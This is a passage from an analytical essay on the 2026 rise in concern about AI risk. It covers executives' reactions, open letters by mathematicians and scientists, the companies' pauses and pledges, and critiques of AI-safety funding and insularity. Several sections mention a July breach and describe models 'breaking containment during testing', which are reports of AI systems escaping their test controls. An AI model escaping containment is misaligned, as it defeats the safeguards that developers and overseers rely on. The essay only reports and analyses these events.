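Jack Dorsey, who runs the payments company Block, accepted the case for independent evaluation but objected to limits agreed among the leading laboratories. "Preserving a company's commercial advantage is not a safety objective," he wrote, as quoted in Asianet Newsable's *AI Slowdown Debate Splits Tech CEOs* (2026). This is a fair criticism of Amodei, who promises in his essay that companies would keep their commercial advantage during a slowdown. A rule that slows all companies equally also keeps the leading ones ahead. Huang has an obvious interest too, because Nvidia sells the chips.

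The executives had all heard about the same breach. They disagreed mostly about whether companies would correct such faults voluntarily, and a more alarming demonstration might not resolve that disagreement.

### Forty-two mathematicians

On 16 September, 42 mathematicians who were fellows or foreign members of the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, wrote to its president, Paul Nurse. They expressed "extreme concern about the pace of development of AI" and asked the society to tell the government and the media that this was an emergency. Times Higher Education reports that almost 200 researchers had signed within a short time.

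The signatories are not technical leaders in AI, and that was part of their appeal. Ben Green, an Oxford mathematician, explained the letter in *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk* (2026), a guest post on the blog of Terence Tao, one of the world's best-known mathematicians. Green wrote that people often respond to warnings about AI by asking whether they are just hype from the companies, and that mathematicians could see for themselves how fast AI was developing. The *Open Letter to Paul Nurse* states near the top that none of the signatories has any significant involvement with AI companies. Tao supported the letter but could not sign it because he has worked with the industry.

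An OpenAI model had just solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that mathematicians had worked on for about 90 years. The letter's argument starts from progress of this kind:

1. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic now match the top human mathematicians in many parts of the subject, and there is a significant chance that they will soon surpass them.
2. They are very likely to be comparably strong in other technical fields, such as cybersecurity, the control of autonomous weapons, the development of biological and chemical agents, and targeted misinformation.
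3. They are likely to improve as quickly in those fields as they have in mathematics.
4. People should therefore not dismiss former employees' warnings of human extinction as "hype".

The signatories know as much as anyone about the first claim, because they can tell whether a proof is right and judge how hard it was to find. The next two claims are outside their subject. Mathematics suits AI unusually well because a computer can check a formal proof, which gives developers a reliable score to train on. Breaking into a computer is similar, since the attempt plainly works or fails. The July breach was also direct evidence of that skill. Developing a biological agent involves slow laboratory work that no proof checker can replace, so success in mathematics is a poorer guide to whether AI can do it.

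Even great skill in all these fields would lead to harm only if someone misused it or the system pursued a harmful goal of its own, and the safeguards then failed.

Invented numbers can illustrate the difference. Suppose a mathematician gives a 20% chance that AI will be extremely capable within ten years, a 20% chance that someone or something then directs it towards catastrophe, and a 25% chance that the safeguards fail. Her risk estimate is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.25 = 1%. After watching AI overtake her colleagues, she raises the first number to 90%, and the risk becomes 4.5%. A less worried colleague starts with the same first number but gives 2% and 5% for the other two, so the same change raises his estimate from 0.02% to 0.09%. Both have reasoned properly, and both estimates are now 4.5 times as high, but their knowledge of mathematics doesn't help them judge whose other two numbers are better.

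A defender of the letter could say that those numbers should change too, because more capable systems are harder to contain and more useful to criminals. That is plausible, but it is the old argument about control, which people have to judge on other grounds.

The letter supports the fourth claim well, which requires less than a belief in extinction. People who suspect hype think companies exaggerate both what their products can do and how dangerous they are. These 42 people could check the products' abilities for themselves, but mathematicians are no better placed than other careful readers to judge the danger. The letter is good evidence that the signatories are concerned, but it shows little about whether they agree with any particular account of how AI would cause a catastrophe.

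Three months earlier, mathematicians had used the word "hype" to make nearly the opposite point. On 2 June more than 150 professors backed the Leiden Declaration, which warned governments not to "believe the hype" about AI's mathematical abilities and said companies had commercial reasons to overstate them. The Straits Times' *Mathematicians say 'don't believe hype' on AI capabilities* quotes Michael Harris of Columbia University, a co-author of the declaration, on how the laboratories use mathematics to attract investors. Different people may have signed the two texts, so the contrast doesn't show that mathematicians changed their minds over the summer. Counting the names that appear on both would be a first step towards finding out.

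Twenty-five leading mathematicians drew a different lesson from the same progress. In September, they signed a letter about "a general threat to intellectual work", which Mint's *OpenAI vs Mathematicians* describes. They complained that companies rush to announce solutions without explaining the ideas or properly crediting earlier work. They valued solving problems mainly as a way to understand mathematics, and feared that mass-produced answers would hinder that understanding. A mathematician could therefore be deeply impressed by AI and worry mainly about the future of mathematics.

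### The October letter and the tangle of causes

More than 400 members of the scientific community signed another open letter on 13 October. Nichols (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*, reports that they wanted an international body to set standards for containing AI systems during tests. Companies would have to report every security incident in which containment failed, and the reports would eventually become public. David Lie, a University of Toronto professor who signed, said the scientists were concerned about models "breaking containment during testing" and had drafted the letter after talking to people in AI and security.

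These scientists began with a specific kind of failure and proposed a way to record it, whereas the mathematicians reasoned from AI's abilities to a general emergency. Someone who agrees with LeCun that the July breach was bad engineering could readily sign the scientists' letter, since engineers in other fields also report their accidents. The letter may therefore have attracted people who don't expect a catastrophe. Hinton and Bengio also signed, but they had been calling for action since 2023.

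Too much happened at once to tell which event changed people's minds. About eight weeks separated the first news of the breach from the Royal Society letter, and Coxon's resignation, OpenAI's result in mathematics and Amodei's essay all came within one week of September. Anthropic and OpenAI were also preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave their chief executives reason to think about how investors and regulators saw them.

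Suppose a research head's concern rose by ten points on some scale between early July and late September. If the incidents added *a* points, the resignations *b* and the new capabilities *c*, then

*a* + *b* + *c* = 10,

and nothing more follows. The values 8, 1 and 1 fit as well as 1, 1 and 8. To tell them apart, a researcher would need people who had heard about one of these events but not the others, and by mid-September hardly anyone in AI can have been in that position.

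The causes also affected one another. Coxon's resignation was partly a result of the other two causes, since he had cited both. The mathematicians mentioned their own experience and the warnings of former employees. Gioino describes Amodei's essay as a response to Coxon, while Amodei named the breach and faster progress. Altman, Musk and Hassabis were answering Amodei, so their statements and his don't count as four separate judgements.

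Amodei published his essay more than seven weeks after the breach became public. This is weak evidence that the first news of it was not enough on its own, since he may have spent that time waiting for the technical report or writing. The reasons people gave also matched their expertise, with mathematicians citing mathematics and security researchers citing security. People who trust evidence they can check themselves would give such reasons, but so might people who picked up a worry from the news and chose the most respectable explanation for it.

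The summer's events surprised some people less than others. Bengio told AFP on 15 September that "people like me have been expecting this for a long time" (The Straits Times, *'Godfather of AI' says humanity is 'losing control' of the technology*).

### What the companies changed

The companies' actions by mid-September matched their leaders' words only loosely.

| Company | What its leader said about slowing down | What it did or promised |
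|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Amodei called for it | Promised outside evaluators the access that employees have |
| OpenAI | Altman agreed | Paused training of GPT-6 Astra, held back its largest planned training run, and promised evaluators the same access |
| Google | Hassabis called it the right direction | Discussed a shared standards body with Anthropic and OpenAI |
| Meta | Zuckerberg thought it unnecessary | Delayed its Muse AI over safety and security concerns |

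OpenAI's pause in training was the most substantial change, and it came before Altman publicly agreed with Amodei. The Indian Express' *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* reports that the company stopped training GPT-6 Astra, then its most capable model, for just over two weeks before releasing it to a limited group of users. OpenAI was still holding off on its largest planned training run while it put new safeguards in place.

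A company that stops work on its best product during a race loses time to its competitors, so the pause is stronger evidence of concern than a signature. It doesn't show what kind of concern the company had. OpenAI found a fault, stopped to fix it and then continued, which is what Huang recommends. An executive who thought extinction was nonsense might have done the same to avoid another embarrassing breach.

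Anthropic's promise to admit evaluators is useful because outsiders could check whether a later promise to slow down was being kept, but it doesn't slow anything down by itself. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg opposed a slowdown, but his company had meanwhile held back a product, and he described this as "part of our day-to-day work".

Many observers doubted that the industry would slow much. In an interview for *Experts doubtful if AI race can be slowed down* (Das, 2026), the cryptographer Whitfield Diffie said that people who think they can control the speed of development are "just deluding themselves". Gene Munster, an investor quoted by Asianet Newsable, expected a slowdown comparable to going from 200 miles an hour to 195, because he thought no company would let its rivals or China get ahead.

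Amodei hopes to gain "an extra year or two" before models become dangerously capable. If that point is two years away at the present pace, the industry would have to cut its speed by a third to gain one more year, since 2 ÷ (2/3) = 3. The slowdown in Munster's comparison, from 200 to 195, would gain about 19 days (2 ÷ 0.975 − 2 ≈ 0.05 years), only slightly longer than OpenAI's pause, which applied to one model at one company.

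## Critical studies: whether the concern spreads through evidence or through money and careers

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump, blames the alarm about AI in the autumn of 2026 on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of organisations with ties to effective altruism, according to Khaleej Times' *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026). Social scientists had already made a more careful version of this argument. They think the concern spread because a well-funded community offered jobs, prizes and status to people who shared it. If they are right, surveys that find many researchers worried about AI may partly reflect who got hired.

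### Starting from the grants

Shazeda Ahmed, who studies the politics of technology, and four colleagues at Princeton made the main academic case in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024). Ahmed said on the philosophy podcast Overthink (*Episode 101*) that they began in 2022 with grants from the FTX Future Fund, which the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried financed until his company collapsed. They then examined web forums, job boards, research papers and contests.

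The study describes how a community works and recruits, but does not measure what its members believe. Ahmed and colleagues call it an "epistemic community", a group that shares values and ways of producing knowledge. Its members had mostly studied computer science, engineering, mathematics, physics or philosophy, and they tended to read the same few books, including Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Some wore effective altruism merchandise but said they only liked the company. Ahmed found most of the people she interviewed "very earnest".

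The study opens with an invented undergraduate who joins a student group, reads *Superintelligence* and goes on to build language models at a technology company. This account fits people at the start of a career much better than it fits technical leaders, but some professors also took funding. In an interview with Hendrix (2024), *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, Ahmed said the Future Fund had paid for computer scientists to skip a semester's teaching and do research, and that the researchers thought of it as just another grant. These professors changed their work without necessarily sharing the funder's concern, or even knowing about it.

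Princeton CITP, the research centre where the team worked, lists four places where the community forms and passes on its ideas. The first is career advice and web forums. 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organisation with roots in effective altruism, runs a job board sorted by cause and favours causes that are important, tractable and neglected. Ahmed doubts that AI safety still counts as neglected now that it attracts so much money. *From Paperclips to Bombs* reports that on LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers post, moderators check every newcomer's first contribution and some members' votes count for more than others'.

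Forecasting is another way the concern spreads, because a forecast turns a worry into a number that other people can quote. One example is an eight-week debate that Open Philanthropy paid for. The worried side ended up less worried, which counts against the idea that the funder was paying to spread alarm.

Research papers can carry the concern to readers who never visit the forums. In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022), Hendrycks and Mazeika proposed a set of questions about how a piece of research might reduce existential risk. *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks* (2022) answers them in an appendix, which links software for predicting the news to better government decisions, and those decisions to a lower risk of conflict and AI weapons. A machine-learning researcher who opened the paper for its data set would find extinction treated as a normal thing to discuss.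 But the link to catastrophe is loose, so the appendix could also be an example of the relabelling Hobbhahn described.

Prize competitions are the most direct route to technical leaders. The *AI Safety Arguments Competition* offered $20,000 for paragraphs and one-liners aimed at technology executives, machine-learning researchers and policymakers. The organisers wanted "sound arguments that AI risk is real and important", so a sound argument that people exaggerate the risk could not win.

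Other contests rewarded disagreement. Beckstead, of the Future Fund, announced prizes of $15,000 to $1.5 million for work that tested the fund's assumptions about AI. The largest prize was 75 times the budget of the arguments competition. FTX went bankrupt while the contest was open, and Beckstead thought the prizes would probably never be paid. Open Philanthropy (2023) then offered $225,000 for ideas that could change its views on when advanced AI would arrive and how dangerous it would be. A funder that wanted only agreement had little reason to run such contests. Still, entrants had to spend weeks on the funder's question, so even these contests directed attention towards AI risk.

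All four routes would look much the same if the danger were real. Cancer research also has job boards, prizes and rich donors, and cancer is a real danger. To show that people adopted the concern because of money and status, Ahmed and colleagues would have had to compare this community with others, but they chose not to examine other communities in depth.

The paper also had an unusual review. Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, who edited the journal issue, gathered papers about power in AI that were struggling to find a publisher. Earlier reviewers had found some of them too negative or too sweeping. For this issue, the contributors reviewed one another's work. None of this makes the findings wrong, but this kind of review resembles the habit that critics complain about in AI safety.

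### What happened when the money stopped

The AI safety community grew after FTX collapsed in November 2022, though a community that depends on money should shrink when the money stops. FTX's Future Fund had given AI safety about $32 million in half a year, according to an estimate in *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, a 2026 data set on the field's history. Ahmed had asked her co-authors what their study would be worth if the community dissolved within a year, which did not happen.

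But this is a poor test, because ChatGPT came out in the same month and other funders soon gave far more than FTX had. The data set records about $242 million in grants for 2022 and 2023, and $335 million from 2024 to mid-2026. Governments overtook philanthropists as the main source of funding around 2023. Those governments may have judged the evidence for themselves, though Ahmed thinks the community persuaded them.

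Field-building received $326 million of the roughly $764 million in recorded grants, or 43%. That fits Ahmed's emphasis on recruitment, although the category includes some large government programmes. Interpretability fits less well, because interest in it grew quickly with only about $1 million in recorded grants, so researchers did not simply go where the grants were. But the figures leave out salaries, and companies such as Anthropic paid for much of the interpretability research.

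Money also affects which questions people study. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) points out that past grants have mainly gone to technical alignment. Cost may be part of the reason, since a computational paper can cost less than $1,000 while a rigorous study of people using AI can cost hundreds of thousands.

### A small world

In late 2025 the AI publication Transformer ran *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, the best-known case that the field is too closed. It reports that one funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), had put more than $205 million into groups working on advanced AI since January 2024. Many researchers, funders and company staff are also friends, former colleagues or couples, mostly in London and the San Francisco Bay Area. The article warns that such a group may mistake its shared opinions for the truth.

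To join the AI Alignment Forum, applicants must first earn the trust of existing members, even if they work on alignment professionally. David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, asked safety researchers outside universities why they didn't publish at the usual conferences. One common answer was "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me." Naomi Saphra of Harvard compared academics' distrust of the field to the suspicion people feel towards someone "trying to recruit you to their religion".

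Researchers in the field have a reasonable defence for using preprints and forum posts, which get a response within days. Hobbhahn said that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which is a long time in AI. But quick responses from friends don't replace slower review by a stranger who would like to prove the result wrong.

Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder, so at least one publication was free to criticise its funder. This is weak evidence against Ahmed's later worry, in UCLA DataX's *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed*, that journalists placed in newsrooms by philanthropists spread the community's ideology. She also said that about a fifth of the people on TIME's recent lists of influential figures in AI come from AI safety, which could make a minority view look like a consensus.

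In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller analysed 6,442 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 and found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within either safety or ethics. If this figure covers only authors who work purely in one field, random pairing would already give about 51%, because there are 1,233 such safety authors and 1,003 such ethics authors (0.55² + 0.45² ≈ 0.51). The separation is real, but smaller than 83% suggests. Among authors with at least two papers, 51% had worked on both subjects.

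Ethics researchers were nearly as insular as safety researchers. When the groups were measured separately, 68.2% of ethics researchers' collaborations were with each other, compared with 73.5% for safety researchers. Insularity is therefore weak evidence that effective altruist money is responsible, since people who criticise that money behave in much the same way. The study also leaves out preprints and forum posts, where much of the discussion in the community Ahmed describes takes place. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a review of the research literature, finds that much safety research has little to do with existential risk, so many of the safety authors may not belong to that community.

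### Recruiting people to a conclusion

Some of the sharpest criticism comes from people who run student groups and courses. They worry that organisers, who are often not experts in machine learning, present the case for AI risk without its strongest counterarguments. An organiser might quote a survey's median probability of extinction without mentioning how widely the answers varied, or describe instrumental convergence as inevitable. Newcomers skim the reading, notice which answer the group leader prefers, and leave with a conclusion they can't defend.

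Recruiters have an incentive to let this happen, because success usually means another person in the field. *Now What?*, an essay for would-be organisers, uses the term "pyramid scheme argument" for the underlying idea that anyone who brings in two people like themselves has multiplied their impact. If everyone followed this advice, nobody would be left to do the research.

Senior people in the field have noticed similar problems. The safety experts interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) listed "not enough independent thought" among the movement's mistakes, as well as adding to the race by supporting the leading AI companies. The interviewer chose them partly for their range of opinions and partly because they were easy to reach, so their answers don't show how common these views are.

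There is little evidence on how many recruits can argue both sides. The concerned forecasters in the eight-week debate could, but they were not beginners. To test beginners, a course organiser could ask them at the end of the course to write the best case against AI risk, and have a sceptic mark it.

### Fear as advertising

Another explanation is that companies gain when people think AI is powerful enough to be dangerous. Transformer compares them with tobacco companies, which denied the harm their products did. AI companies instead warn of catastrophe and then present themselves as the responsible people who must build the technology before someone worse does.

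Commentators on the right make this argument more bluntly. The Dossier's *AI Doomers Don’t Want to Stop AI. They Want to Control It* argues that warnings help Anthropic to "hype a reportedly $2 trillion IPO". Its follow-up, *The AI Doomers Have Awakened a Sleeping Giant*, describes Amodei's slowdown plan as an attempt to form a cartel, since smaller rivals could not afford to comply with the rules. The objection about rivals is serious, and Jack Dorsey made it too, but it is an objection to a policy. A company could seek a cartel whether or not its product was dangerous. The Dossier also concedes that most people who warn about AI are sincere.

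The philosopher Émile Torres, who belonged to the movement for ten years and now attacks it, thinks profit is at most half of the explanation. Torres told Hendrix that ideas about superintelligence influenced the founders of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic before large companies thought they could make money from them. Shane Legg's 2011 interview fits this account. If the founders held these beliefs before they had products, the beliefs can't have begun as advertising, though they may have become advertising since.

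Commercial incentives also favour dismissing the risk. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that the company had "a much, much lower bar" for claims about how good AI would be than for discussion of its downsides. Policy, communications and legal staff read papers before release and commented mostly on how the work would look. Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, blames effective altruism for unfounded panic, according to Free Press Journal's *'Attempted Coup'*. Palantir sells AI software, so its interest in playing down the risk is as clear as Anthropic's alleged interest in spreading fear.

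The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) draws a stronger conclusion from this pressure in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*. If companies were using fear as marketing, he argues, they would not discourage their staff from talking about it, and worried employees would not need to resign before speaking. One of his examples is Robert O'Callahan, who left a Google team designing faster and cheaper AI chips because he thought AI was already advancing too quickly. The argument works well against the claim that companies want as much fear as possible, but less well against the claim that a company wants its chief executive to give measured warnings and everyone else to keep quiet.

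### Why the source of a belief sometimes matters

Defenders of AI safety reply that the origin of an argument doesn't settle whether it is sound. The off-switch calculation gives the same answer whether Coefficient Giving, Nvidia or nobody paid the person who did it. They are right, but most people don't check the calculation. They hear that many experts are worried, so it matters a good deal why those experts are worried.

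Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that the risk is serious. A researcher whose career depends on the concern might say "I'm worried" with a probability of 90% if the risk were serious and 80% if it were not, so hearing it would raise her estimate only to about 11%. An independent researcher might say the same thing with a probability of 50% if the risk were serious and 10% if it were not, so hearing it from him would raise her estimate to about 36%. If either researcher shows her an argument she can check, she can judge it without considering who pays the researcher.

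For this reason, concern among people without ties to the funders or the companies is especially informative. The mathematicians who wrote to the Royal Society stressed their independence from AI companies, and Turing and Good raised the concern decades before anyone could build a career on it. Bengio was already eminent when he became concerned and, by his own account, had not wanted to believe the warnings.

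Even so, independent people may have first heard the arguments because someone paid to spread them. Bengio signed the 2015 open letter, which came out of a conference that Jaan Tallinn helped to fund, but he became alarmed only after ChatGPT was released. He may have known the arguments partly because of such funding and accepted them partly because AI had progressed. Nadav Brandes, a genetics researcher at an effective altruism conference in October 2026, told the news agency AFP that without the movement's pioneers "nobody would still today take this issue very seriously" (republished in Khaleej Times). Ahmed could cite this praise in support of her case.

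### Evidence that would separate the explanations

The most direct test would compare funded and unfunded researchers who know the arguments equally well. Field came closest by asking the same people about both their knowledge and their opinions. However, most of the safety researchers in that survey came from a single fellowship, so the people who knew the arguments best tended to be those who already had a place in safety research.

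A better survey would ask each researcher to write the strongest case for and against catastrophic risk, have judges score the answers without knowing who wrote them, and then compare the risk estimates of funded and unfunded researchers with similar scores. If funded researchers put the chance of catastrophe at 20% on average and equally knowledgeable unfunded ones put it at 18%, funding would matter little. If the unfunded researchers put it at 5%, the critics would have a much stronger case. They would still need to show that the funding came before the concern, because people who are already worried are more likely to apply for it.

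The collapse of FTX could help test whether funding shapes these views. It cut off some grants and forced some recipients to return money, for reasons unrelated to their beliefs. Someone could compare what these people now think and work on with the views and work of grantees who kept their money. ChatGPT reached both groups, so it would not distort this comparison as it distorts the overall trend. The groups would be small, and many people who lost a grant probably found another, but the study would not require new grants.

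Better disclosure would make larger comparisons possible. When Ahmed presented her work at Princeton, the psychologist Molly Crockett asked whether the community discloses its funding, as researchers with tobacco funding are expected to. Ahmed told Hendrix that she had found nearly the opposite, with forum users advising one another to play down links to effective altruism. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes that safety papers name all their funding and conflicts of interest, and that failed results also be published. The same rule would need to cover company papers that play down the risk. Otherwise, readers would learn only who funds the people who are worried about it.
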